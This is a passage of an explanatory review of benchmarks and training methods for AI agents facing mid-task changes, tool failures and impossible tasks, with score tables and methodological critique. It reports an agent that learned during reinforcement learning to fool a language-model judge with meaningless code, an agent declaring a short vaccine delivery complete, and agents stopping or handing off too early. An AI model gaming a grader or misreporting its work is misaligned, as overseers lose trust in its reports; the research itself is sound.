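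However, sharing can cause a different problem if the reward includes a small penalty for each call. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and half the attempts in every group search again. In a group without a change, the attempts that search again get a reward of 0.97 and the others get 0.98. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which is only 0.005 here, so searching again gets an advantage of −1. In a group where the fare changes, the rewards are 0.97 and −0.02, and searching again gets an advantage of +1. If both kinds of group are equally common, the two effects cancel, even though searching again lowers the reward by only 0.01 when nothing changes and raises it by 0.99 when the fare changes.

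Leaving out the division, as some variants of GRPO do, solves this. The careful attempts then get −0.005 in one kind of group and +0.495 in the other. So developers should probably share the change within a group, vary it between groups, and not rescale each group separately. Attempts take different steps, so they can share only the trigger and its random seed, and the change may still come at a different point in each.

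Hui and colleagues used REINFORCE++, a related method that normalises over the whole batch instead of within each group. They made four attempts at each of 32 tasks per training step. The trigger is part of the task, so all four attempts at a task shared it. They did not compare this arrangement with any other.

### How models scored

Of STT-Arena's 227 tasks, 71 are easy, 67 medium, 59 hard and 30 impossible. Easy tasks need at most one corrective action, while hard ones can involve a chain of changes that forces the agent to rebuild its whole plan. The tasks cover nine types of change.

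| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Window expiry | A hotel booking times out while the agent is still planning |
| Priority reorder | A flight moves to an earlier time, so the transfers no longer fit |
| Quota reset | Promotional tickets expire at midnight |
| Site mismatch | A reserved vehicle moves to another depot |
| Dependency block | A warehouse lockdown stops all later deliveries |
| Route restriction | New customs rules close a cross-border route |
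| Resource shift | High demand draws cars away from residential areas |
| Failure cascade | An outage at a hub disrupts regional stocks |
| Handoff failure | A medical sample misses its time slot because clocks disagree |

The agents could take up to 50 turns, with one tool call per turn. Their instructions were to prefer querying the environment before changing anything, so they already had some encouragement to check. The overall score is the average over all tasks and three runs.

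| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8% | 31.3% | 23.7% | 52.2% | 35.39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 29.9% | 24.3% | 52.2% | 34.51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6% | 30.4% | 21.5% | 52.2% | 33.19% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.6% | 27.9% | 15.8% | 63.3% | 32.16% |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 33.8% | 21.9% | 17.5% | 54.5% | 28.78% |
| GLM-5.1 | 35.2% | 23.4% | 15.3% | 41.1% | 27.31% |
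| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.9% | 20.4% | 15.3% | 45.6% | 26.29% |

With 227 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about three points, so the order of the top few models is unreliable. All models did relatively well on window expiry, site mismatch and resource shift. They did worst on priority changes, route restrictions, failure cascades and failed handoffs, which usually affect several later steps.

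Even the best of eight attempts solved fewer than half the tasks. The tasks may be hard, but some may also be flawed. The pipeline does not require a successful run of each task, so the share that a perfect agent could pass is unknown.

To see how much the changes mattered, Hui and colleagues removed the triggers and rebuilt the checklists to match. All four models they tested did worse with the triggers than without, and the ranking of the models changed. But adapting to a change takes extra steps, so part of the drop may come from longer tasks.

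Singh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the environment and keeping the request and the grader the same, although their changes were present from the start of the task. On the easiest of their three task sets, GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 89.4% to 74.2%. GPT-5.5's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 0.3, which supports the finding that scores in an unchanging environment poorly predict which model adapts best.

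No STT-Arena scores for newer models appear to be public. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) reused the environments for a different problem, in which the user changes the request partway through. Its results are therefore not comparable, but they suggest that old information in the conversation may hurt performance. GPT-5 passed 11% of 120 tasks when it kept the work already done and the full conversation, the same as when it started from scratch. It passed 52% when it kept the work but saw only a summary of what was done and what remained.

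Kadu and colleagues tested newer models on two tasks of their own. In one, a clinic session changes location without notice after the agent has seen the original location. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 attempts without help, in 2 of 16 with a reminder and a link to the original record, and in 15 of 16 when the confirmation page showed the current location. In the other task, the limit on an insurance payment changes. Opus 5 rechecked the limit without help and succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 without help and 9 of 10 when the software showed the current policy again. The insurance instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted Opus 5 to check. The samples are small, but they suggest that a strong model able to check for changes may not do so when the task gives it no reason to.

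### Three ways to fail

Hui and colleagues found three recurring failures and published an example of each: not noticing a change, mistaking its cause and not verifying the result.

They call the first *stale-state execution*. An agent had to start irrigating a field at 07:00. It assumed that a schedule already existed and asked for one called "SCHED_C", but the tool replied that it didn't exist. The agent then guessed more than 20 other names, never considering that there might be no schedule and that it should create one. The record doesn't show a schedule disappearing, so this is an example of keeping to a wrong assumption, which may have been wrong from the start.

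The second is *misdiagnosis of dynamic triggers*. One agent was booking a journey from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule required transit visas for some passengers. The booking tool rejected the passenger as ineligible for the route. The agent tried several formats for the passenger number, then retried the booking in case the seat had been briefly unavailable. It finally chose a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applied.

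The third is *missing post-adaptation verification*. An agent had to deliver 500 doses of vaccine. A cold-storage failure made the doses in the first warehouse unusable, so the agent correctly turned to a second warehouse and sent the 320 doses it found there. The dispatch tool reported success, and the agent declared the task complete, although the delivery was 180 doses short and a third warehouse had 200.

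### Refining the recordings and training a small model

The three failures also guided the preparation of training data. Even successful recordings can contain blind retries or end without a final check. In *trajectory refinement*, a language model edits the recordings in three passes, moving, deleting or rewriting steps. The first pass replaces blind retries after the change with a diagnosis. The second makes the agent read the current state before it continues, and the third adds a check of the final result. If the model moves or alters a tool call, the recorded reply may no longer match what the environment would have returned, so a developer should replay every edited recording and grade it again.

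Hui and colleagues built STT-Agent-4B by fine-tuning a model with four billion parameters on 2,212 refined recordings, then training it for up to 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the table, the figure for solvable tasks combines the easy, medium and hard levels.

| Model | Solvable | Impossible | Overall | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, the baseline | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.57% | 7.6 |
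| After fine-tuning on unrefined recordings | 19.5% | 47.0% | 23.10% | 32.7 |
| After fine-tuning on refined recordings | 19.6% | 61.1% | 25.11% | 15.3 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.17% | not reported |

Fine-tuning nearly doubled the score on solvable tasks. The size of the gain is a little uncertain because the first two rows may start from different models. The model card for Miaow-Lab's *STT-Agent-RL* gives the starting point as Qwen-3-4B-Base, but the baseline has the name Qwen's developers normally use for the version they already trained to follow instructions.

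Refinement halved the number of calls, which is a clear benefit. But nearly all of its two-point gain in the overall score came from only 30 impossible tasks, and the score on easy tasks fell slightly, from 28.2% to 26.8%. The model may have learned from the refined recordings to recognise real dead ends, or just to give up more readily. Counting how often each version wrongly declares a solvable task impossible would help distinguish these explanations.

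Reinforcement learning added another two points, this time mostly on solvable tasks. The gain is modest, but it came from at most 12,800 attempts.

STT-Agent-4B scores 27.17% on STT-Arena, behind all five closed models in the study and behind DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-3.5-397B and, narrowly, GLM-5.1. The claim in the paper's abstract that it "outperforms frontier LLMs on STT-Arena" is therefore wrong for most of the leading models. It does beat several large open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5, and has the highest score of any model on impossible tasks. That is impressive for such a small model, but its training tasks came from the same pipeline as the test tasks, and the same large model wrote both, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with how that model writes tasks.

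A more serious gap is that Hui and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model on the same tasks with the triggers removed, as a control. STT-Agent-4B may have improved because it practised coping with change, but it may also have learned to format tool calls, persist for longer and follow the conventions of these particular environments, all of which it could have learned without triggers. The results show that the whole training procedure works on STT-Arena, but not that the injected changes caused the improvement.

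Later work by Yang and colleagues has the same gap, though one of its comparisons gives a hint. They fine-tuned models on 2,095 recordings of tasks with injected changes and tested them on other benchmarks, including ToolMaze, in which tools fail or return corrupted results. They also trained the 4B model on smaller, equally sized sets, one of which left out changes to the environment's state, such as a resource becoming unavailable.

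| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Recordings | ToolMaze, no failures | ToolMaze, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.25% | 21.25% |
| All kinds of change | 2,095 | 65.00% | 25.38% |
| All kinds of change | 1,048 | 61.75% | 24.13% |
| No changes to the environment's state | 1,048 | 61.00% | 19.06% |

The full training helped more when nothing failed than when something did, so much of the gain probably came from better general skill with tools. But the last two rows differ by less than a point without failures and by five points with them. The model trained without changes to the environment's state improved on undisturbed tasks but did slightly worse than the untrained model on disturbed ones. This is the expected result if agents learn to cope with such changes only by encountering them. However, each result comes from a single trained model, and the sets may differ in the tasks they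 contain.

Singh and colleagues compared training with and without altered environments on command-line tasks, a comparison that STT-Arena lacks. Standard training improved performance on both ordinary and altered tasks but left a large gap between them. Adding altered environments to the training further improved performance on altered tasks that the model had not seen. Their alterations are in place from the first step, so they never make something the agent has already observed out of date. An equivalent experiment with mid-task changes would require training two copies of one model on the same STT-Arena tasks for the same number of steps, one with the triggers on and one with them off, and testing each copy with and without changes.

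## Environments that keep moving while the agent works

In STT-Arena, a change happens only when the agent makes a particular query, so nothing changes while the model is thinking. Outside such benchmarks, colleagues answer messages and shops restock at any time. Some environments therefore run a clock that keeps going whatever the agent does. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, built around a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, calendar, shopping and taxis. Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios about ten fictional users, and variants of some of these bring the total to 1,120.

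### Events on a running clock

Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments, a platform that Meta introduced in *ARE* (2025). The platform keeps a queue of events. A developer can schedule an event for a fixed time, such as a friend's message one minute after the start, or for a set delay after another event. A developer can also make an event happen only after several others have all happened. The same starting state and random seed always produce the same schedule, so developers can repeat a run.

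The simulated phone's clock keeps running while the model generates text, so if that takes 40 seconds, any message due in those 40 seconds arrives. The agent can read the time, pause for a set period, or pause until the next notification. During a pause, the software skips from one event to the next, so a scenario that spans hours takes minutes to run.

In the earlier formula for the chance that a fact has changed, n was the number of steps the agent had taken since it last looked. When the environment keeps changing while the agent works, n has to be the time elapsed since then, including time spent thinking. An agent that thinks longer before acting may choose better, but it acts on older information.

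### Looking again, waiting and being interrupted

A running clock also requires the agent to make decisions that a single trigger does not, such as how often to check for changes. In one kind of Gaia2 task, the user wants red running shoes as soon as the shop has them in size 6 for under $100. By default, the platform doesn't notify the agent of new products, so the agent has to keep searching the shop. If it searches too rarely, it buys the shoes late, and if it searches constantly, it may reach its 200-step limit.

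Other tasks test whether the agent can wait. For example, the user asks the agent to message the colleagues they are meeting that day to ask who will order the cab. If nobody answers within three minutes, the agent should order one itself. The checker accepts an action from 5 seconds before the due time to 25 seconds after it, so an agent fails if it orders at once, or if it starts deliberating at the three-minute mark and takes 40 seconds.

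The agent can also receive information it didn't request. In an example from *ARE*, the user's mother has promised to send a password, and the agent is searching the chat app for it when it arrives by email instead. A notification alerts the agent, which stops searching and forwards the password to the user's father. Many scenarios also include distracting messages that resemble the relevant ones, so the agent can't simply act on every message.

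Notifications reach the model only at the start of its next step. If a colleague writes "I've ordered the cab" while the model is composing its own order, that order still goes through.

Gaia2's Adaptability scenarios use much less of this machinery than the name suggests. In a typical one, the agent arranges a property viewing with the user's friend Kaida and reports back. Kaida then replies that she prefers another property or time, and the agent has to update the arrangements. The reply always comes after the agent's report, the platform announces it, and the user has already said what to do if Kaida suggests a change. Adaptability therefore tests whether an agent can revise a plan after it learns of a change, but it is a weak test of whether the agent would notice an unannounced one. Running the same scenarios at the platform's lowest notification setting, which announces only the user's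 messages, would test whether agents check for Kaida's reply themselves.

### Grading actions instead of the final state

STT-Arena's checker inspects the final state, while Gaia2's compares the agent's *write* actions with a reference solution. Write actions are those that change something, such as sending an email. Gaia2's checker ignores read actions, so the agent can take any number of them.

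The checker first tests whether the agent used each writing tool exactly as often as the reference did. It then goes through the reference actions in dependency order and looks for a matching agent action for each. Details such as an email's identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges whether free text means the same. The agent must also have completed every action the matched action depends on. If the reference specifies a delay, the agent's timing must fall within the allowed window. The scenario counts as solved only if every reference action has a match.

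Froger and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with human labels on 450 trajectories. The two agreed in 98% of cases, and 99% of the trajectories that the checker passed were correct. A language model that judged whole trajectories agreed with the labels in 72% of cases, and only 53% of those it passed were correct. According to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which adapted Gaia2 for other agents, the reference solutions pass in all 800 scenarios, so the tasks are solvable. STT-Arena did not establish this for its own tasks.

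This accuracy makes the checker a reasonable training reward, and Froger and colleagues have used it as one in reinforcement learning experiments. On search tasks, where the only write action is the final answer, the agent learned to fool the language-model judge by filling its answer with increasingly complicated code that contained no real information. Adding a check on the answer's style stopped this. Froger and colleagues report no scores for the trained agents.

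An outside group has also trained on Gaia2. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 458 scenarios, including adaptability and time-sensitive ones, and kept 189 with different fictional users for testing. They ran eight copies in parallel, periodically replaced weak copies with strong ones and varied the training settings. The resulting agents were better than those from eight independent runs with the same computing time. But both methods used the same training scenarios, so the comparison doesn't show what the running clock or the unexpected events contributed.

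Two features of the checker could teach an agent the wrong behavior. The number of write actions has to match, so an agent that enters a meeting at the wrong time, then notices and corrects the mistake, will fail. Froger and colleagues see this strictness as an advantage for safety, since some mistakes do harm before anyone corrects them. But when the checker is used as a training reward, the agent gets no credit for checking its work after acting, unlike in the flight task in the previous section. The timing windows also make the reward depend on how fast the model runs. An agent trained on fast hardware might learn to deliberate for longer than the windows allow on a slower server.

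### Scores by capability

Froger and colleagues ran every model three times in the same simple loop. The table gives the percentage of scenarios solved. Ambiguity tests whether the agent recognises unclear or contradictory requests. Noise adds tool failures and irrelevant events, and Agent2Agent makes the agent work through other agents instead of using the apps itself. The DeepSeek scores come from Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*.

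| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 24.2 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
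| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 1.7 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 21.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

All these scores date from September 2025, and the leaderboard had no newer entries by June 2026. The models tested are more than a year behind the best models of December 2026.

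Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking has the highest Adaptability score, though its lead over GPT-5 (high) is within the margin of error. The scores understate how well agents adapt, because a run normally stops if the agent gets the first part of the task wrong, so some failures happened before anything changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 did equally well on Execution, but DeepSeek solved nearly twice as many Adaptability scenarios. As in STT-Arena, performance on undisturbed tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapts.

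GPT-5 did worse on time-sensitive tasks when it reasoned longer. As its reasoning effort rose from minimal to low to high, its Time score fell from 5.2 to 2.3 to 0, while its Execution and Adaptability scores each more than doubled. The much weaker GPT-4o did better on time-sensitive tasks than GPT-5 did at any setting. Longer reasoning presumably didn't hurt Adaptability scores because Kaida replies only after the agent has reported, however long that takes.

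To separate slowness from other weaknesses, Froger and colleagues repeated the Time scenarios so that thinking took no simulated time. The score of GPT-5 (high) rose from 0 to 34.4%, and that of Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1 to 26.7%. GPT-5 could therefore often complete the task, but too slowly to meet the original timing. Nearly two thirds of its attempts failed even with unlimited time to think, so speed was not its only problem.

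Thinking does not always make an agent late. Claude 4 Sonnet scored about the same on Time with and without thinking, perhaps because the thinking version wrote more at each step but took fewer steps. Letting GPT-5 (low) make several tool calls at once saved more than three minutes per Time scenario on average but did not raise its score. Some of these scenarios last only five minutes, so a slow agent can finish minutes sooner and still miss every deadline.

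The clock also makes long scenarios slow to run, which matters for training. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) moved Gaia2 to a platform whose clock follows real time while the agent is busy and jumps ahead when nothing is happening, so a simulated month takes hours. Ordinary products such as Claude Code can run on it as agents without a special tool for waiting. In 1,050 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, every event arrived on time, and two runs of the same scenario gave different results about as often on different platforms as on the same one.

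### Games that move while the model thinks

Timing in Gaia2 depends on the speed of both the model and the server. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the server's influence by measuring time in tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates. In its Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a game advances one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

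The three games involve different kinds of change. In Freeway the agent crosses a road between moving cars, in Snake it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares meals with a partner who acts independently. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each is averaged over 32 runs per game.

A *reactive* agent, based on DeepSeek-V3, had to answer within each game step. It answered in time but planned badly, and its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. A *planning* agent, based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, could think across several steps. On games of medium difficulty, it scored 0.92 at the slowest speed and 0.05 at the fastest. In one Snake game, it planned sensibly for a position the snake had already left, and crashed into a wall.

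Wen and colleagues then ran both models at once, in a system they call AgileThinker. The planner keeps running while the reactive model chooses each move using the planner's unfinished reasoning and the latest state of the game. AgileThinker scored 0.50 on hard games and 0.58 at the fastest speed. Cutting the planner short worked far worse, because the interrupted reasoning seldom ended in a usable move.

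### Training with the clock running

AgileThinker adds a second model at run time and trains neither. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single model can learn when to think and when to act. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on versions of Snake and Frogger, another road-crossing game. One copy trained in the usual way, with the game paused while it thought, and other copies trained in games that kept moving.

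The researchers added three changes to the training one by one. First, the game kept moving while the model reasoned. Next, the software inserted each new game state into the model's input during its reasoning, instead of waiting until the model had acted. Finally, training began with a slow game and gradually sped it up. The table gives the share of the possible reward that the model earned in Snake when the game advanced every 200, 100 and 50 tokens.

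| Training | New layouts of the training tasks | A task absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Game pauses during thinking | 0.16 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 / 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.56 / 0.52 |
| New states also arrive mid-thought | 0.94 / 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.56 / 0.57 |
| Speed also increases gradually | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.73 / 0.60 |

The first two copies had the same starting model, tasks and number of training steps, and differed only in whether the world moved while they were thinking. STT-Arena lacks this kind of control. Training in a moving world raised the score by about 50 points at the higher speeds. Improved general skill cannot explain the gap, because the copy trained with pauses played very well when it had time. In the unfamiliar Frogger task, none of its games ended in a bad move. At the fastest speed, it lost every game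 because a car hit it while it was still thinking.

A copy that had to answer within every interval never ran out of time, but at the fastest speed 76% of its games ended in a bad move and it won 24%. The copy with all three changes won 69%. Averaged over all speeds, the model trained with pauses earned 18% of the possible reward on unfamiliar tasks, with or without AgileThinker's two threads. The model trained with the full method earned 83%.

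These agents learned to budget their thinking, but not to look for changes. Observations arrived automatically, as they did for the robot hand. The experiment also used one small model in simple games. Gradually increasing the speed requires control over the clock, which a developer has in simulation but not in a real office.

### A grid whose rules and controls change

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) also pauses the game while the model thinks, but changes far more between its moves. The agent has to collect three key fragments on a square grid and leave through a door. It sees only the 5 × 5 area around it, sometimes incorrectly, and uses energy to see further or reveal hidden squares.

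Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliably actions work and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps, the game moves the agent to another square. Dangerous squares spread throughout the game. At step 100, the agent's own abilities change. For example, its moves may fail more often, or looking may use more energy. This change imitates an update to an agent's model or tools in the middle of a job.

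Each model played 50 games on each size of grid. The table gives the share won and, in brackets, the average number of steps in winning games.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

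Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress that the ranking changes with grid size, but chance could account for much of this, because with 50 games each score has a standard error of six or seven points. They also varied one factor at a time, with everything else switched off, and found that GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the game moved it every ten steps. Those tests used only five games per setting, which is too few to show that disruption helps.

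The change in the agent's own abilities probably had little effect on the four stronger models' wins, which came on average well before step 100. Games that lasted longer were already going badly, so the results can't show how much the change hurt. The change would have to come around step 15 or 20 to test whether an agent notices that its own moves have become less reliable.

The study records when agents look. The four stronger models looked mostly in the first few steps and then almost stopped, although they were told in the instructions that the world could change and some of the shifts appeared in the game's log. This resembles a policy suited to an unchanging world, but it is not clearly a mistake here, because looking uses energy and cannot reveal a change in the weather. Comparing how often agents look just before and just after the game moves them would be more informative, since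 looking is most useful when an agent has landed somewhere new.

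## When a route is blocked or the task becomes impossible

After noticing a failure, an agent has to decide whether to retry, switch to another route, or stop and tell the user that the task can't be completed. Apart from STT-Arena's impossible tasks, the environments described so far nearly always leave some way to finish, so agents get little practice at stopping.

### Three scenarios that start with the same error

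*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds tool failures to existing benchmarks. Its software sits between the agent and the tools and assigns each episode one of three scenarios. In the first, individual calls fail at random, but every route stays open. In the second, the task has two equivalent routes, and the software blocks one for the whole episode. In the third, it blocks every route that could complete the task.

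If all failures were random, an agent that retries blindly might look robust because the fault happened to clear, and a sensible agent might fail through bad luck. A developer who sets the scenario in advance knows which response was right.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a laptop. The agent calls `get_order_details` and gets a timeout.

| Scenario | What happens next | Right response |
|---|---|---|
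| Random failures only | A second call returns the order | Retry |
| One route blocked | `get_order_details` keeps failing, but `get_orders_for_user`, which lists all the customer's orders, works | Switch |
| Every route blocked | Both tools keep failing | Stop, tell the customer that the exchange has not gone through, and pass the case to a person |

### The injection algorithm

The software handles each tool call as follows.

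1. If the scenario blocks the tool, the software returns a failure message without running the call.
2. Otherwise, if the episode has had fewer than five random failures and this tool has not just failed twice in a row, the software draws an outcome at random. The call works normally with probability 0.60, returns a visible error with probability 0.26 and returns a silently corrupted result with probability 0.14.
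3. In all remaining cases, the call works normally.

The visible errors are timeouts, rate limits, server errors, garbled replies, authorisation errors and errors about changed fields. With these errors, the tool never runs, so the shop's records stay as they were and a retry is safe. With silent corruption, the tool runs and the software alters only the reply, by emptying fields, substituting old values or shifting numbers by 10 to 25%. If the reply to a refund shows the wrong amount, the refund still went through, and repeating the call could issue a second one.

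A real payment service may take the money and then time out, but Chen and colleagues do not simulate this. An agent trained only in their environment could learn that retrying after a timeout is always safe, and then pay twice. Checking whether the first payment went through before retrying would prevent this.

The limit on consecutive failures also gives something away. Suppose the scenario blocks 10% of tools, and its failure messages look like ordinary errors. After one visible error, the chance that the tool is blocked is

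0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.26) ≈ 0.30

After two errors in a row, the probability that the route is blocked is about 0.62. After three it is 1, because the training environment never produces more than two random failures in a row. An agent could therefore learn to switch routes after three errors. Real services can fail at random three or more times in a row, so it would be better to vary the maximum number of consecutive random failures between episodes.

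### Scores and recovery training

Chen and colleagues tested seven open models on ten sets of customer-service and function-calling tasks. With faults in 40% of calls, scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points, and the one exception is within the margin of error. GLM-4.7 fell from 89.5% to 68.4% on telecom tasks, and Qwen3-235B fell from 57.9% to 42.1% on one set of retail tasks. The researchers intended a severe test, and most real services produce far fewer faults.

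They tried two remedies on the small model Qwen3-4B. The first is a "memory" in the prompt that lists how often earlier episodes recovered from each error, which tools can replace which, and rules such as retrying at least once. The second is reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks, using a method related to GRPO. Training began with random failures only, then added blocked routes, and ended with a mix in which 25% of episodes were impossible. The table shows the share of 402 new tasks solved.

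| Version of Qwen3-4B | No failures | Failures, standard tools | Failures, extra alternative tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, memory removed for the test | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with memory | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

The training had a real but modest effect, and the text in the prompt helped more. The training effect may have been modest partly because each group of 16 attempts mixed eight with failures and eight without, which weakens the signal in GRPO. At the untrained model's success rates, and ignoring partial credit, a success despite failures would get an advantage of about 1.2 in a mixed group, compared with about 2.0 if all 16 attempts faced failures.

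In two published episodes, the untrained model transferred the customer to a human after a single error, while the trained model retried or switched approaches and finished the task. So agents can also stop too early, and encouraging them to stop isn't enough to teach them when to stop.

### Why a score for completed tasks cannot teach stopping

In Chen and colleagues' training, an agent earns up to 1 for completing a task and up to 0.3 for completing part of it, but nothing for correctly reporting that the task is impossible. If no attempt at an impossible task earns partial credit, every attempt earns zero, and that group of attempts gives no training signal.

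The wider problem is that under such a score it never pays to stop. Let p be the chance that the task is still solvable, and v the chance that the agent completes a solvable task if it carries on. Carrying on earns pv on average and stopping earns 0, so carrying on is at least as good however small p becomes. If a correct stop earns r instead, stopping is better when

(1 − p)r > pv, or p < r / (r + v)

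With r = 0.5 and v = 0.8, the agent should stop once p falls below about 0.38.

Chen and colleagues left out such a reward because it might teach agents to give up early. The worry is justified for a weak model. Three quarters of the episodes in the final mix are solvable, and the untrained model completes 20 to 32% of solvable tasks when tools fail, so it would earn between 0.15 and 0.24 per episode by always trying. Always giving up would earn it 0.25 with r = 1, but only 0.125 with r = 0.5. Lowering the reward for stopping, or introducing the impossible tasks later in training, would remove the incentive to always give up.

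A search agent trained without any reward for stopping behaves as the formula predicts. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tests agents with a search tool that withholds results when its documents don't contain the answer. With this tool, three ordinary models declined to answer an average of 83.7% of such questions, up from 24.4% with a normal tool. Search-R1, which was never rewarded for answering "unknown" in training, declined in under 1% of episodes. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also declined only 3.2% of the time, so the missing reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

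Checkers can give credit for stopping. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent passes a pair only by getting both right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. Across 17 models, agents acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and held back in 59.1% of those that didn't. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. When the reason to stop emerged during the task and the agent failed to stop, it had already seen that reason in a tool result 74% of the time.

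In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in industrial data analysis, where an agent should stop if, for example, its own test shows that a measuring gauge is unreliable. Thirteen models chose correctly at 92% of the points where they should continue and 19% of those where they should not. Telling the highest-scoring agent that it was allowed to stop raised its accuracy at points where it should not continue from 23% to 79%, but lowered its accuracy at points where it should continue from 82% to 67%. Most of the other agents improved much less.

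### Failures that look like ordinary results

ToolMaze, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built for *When Tools Fail*, also counts a sensible stop as a recovery. Each of its 400 tasks is run without faults and with four kinds of fault. An explicit fault returns an error, while an implicit one returns a well-formed but wrong result, such as a negative stock count, and either can be temporary or lasting. The *recovery rate* is the share of runs with a fault where the agent retried successfully, found another route or stopped because there was none.

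The paper's abstract reports that implicit failures lower this rate "by around 37%", but the figure is a gap of 37.15 percentage points, averaged over nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail. The rates for implicit faults below are calculated by subtraction.

| Fault | Explicit | Implicit | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.75 |
| Lasting | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.54 |
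| Average | 59.8% | 22.6% | 37.15 |

The average recovery rate fell by about 62% in relative terms, so the abstract understates the result. The drop is smaller for lasting faults because agents seldom recovered from those even when they saw an error.

The warning in the prompt greatly helped some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.25% of tasks when nothing failed. With temporary implicit faults, it completed 6.75% without the warning and 43.25% with it, so it could evidently spot many of the bad results once it expected them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a test of more specific help, in which notices attached to tool results named the problem and the tools for fixing it. Success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

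Agents did best on ToolMaze tasks with a simple substitute for the failed tool, and worse on tasks with no alternative, where they should stop if the fault persists. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on undisturbed tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery rate.

### Choosing the cheapest remaining route

When several routes remain, the agent also has to choose well among them. In *CostBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) give each travel-planning tool a price and ask the agent to reach its goal as cheaply as possible. Some tools perform one step, and others combine several steps for slightly more or less than the total price of the separate steps. Partway through, the environment may ban a tool, change the user's preferences, change the prices or remove some of the combined tools. The agent is told about the first two kinds of change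 but not the others. The goal stays reachable throughout, so the benchmark tests whether the agent can switch routes but not whether it stops when a task becomes impossible.

The main score gives credit only for the cheapest sequence of calls, so an agent that reaches the goal by a slightly more expensive route gets none. On five-step tasks, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence 95.5% of the time when nothing changed and about 20 percentage points less often after a price change. In the hardest price-change setting, it did so 34.9% of the time. These results are for 2025 models.

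Price changes reduced the models' performance more than banning a tool did, even though the ban altered the best route more. Liu, Qian and colleagues suggest this is because the agents received a message about the ban but had to notice the new prices themselves.

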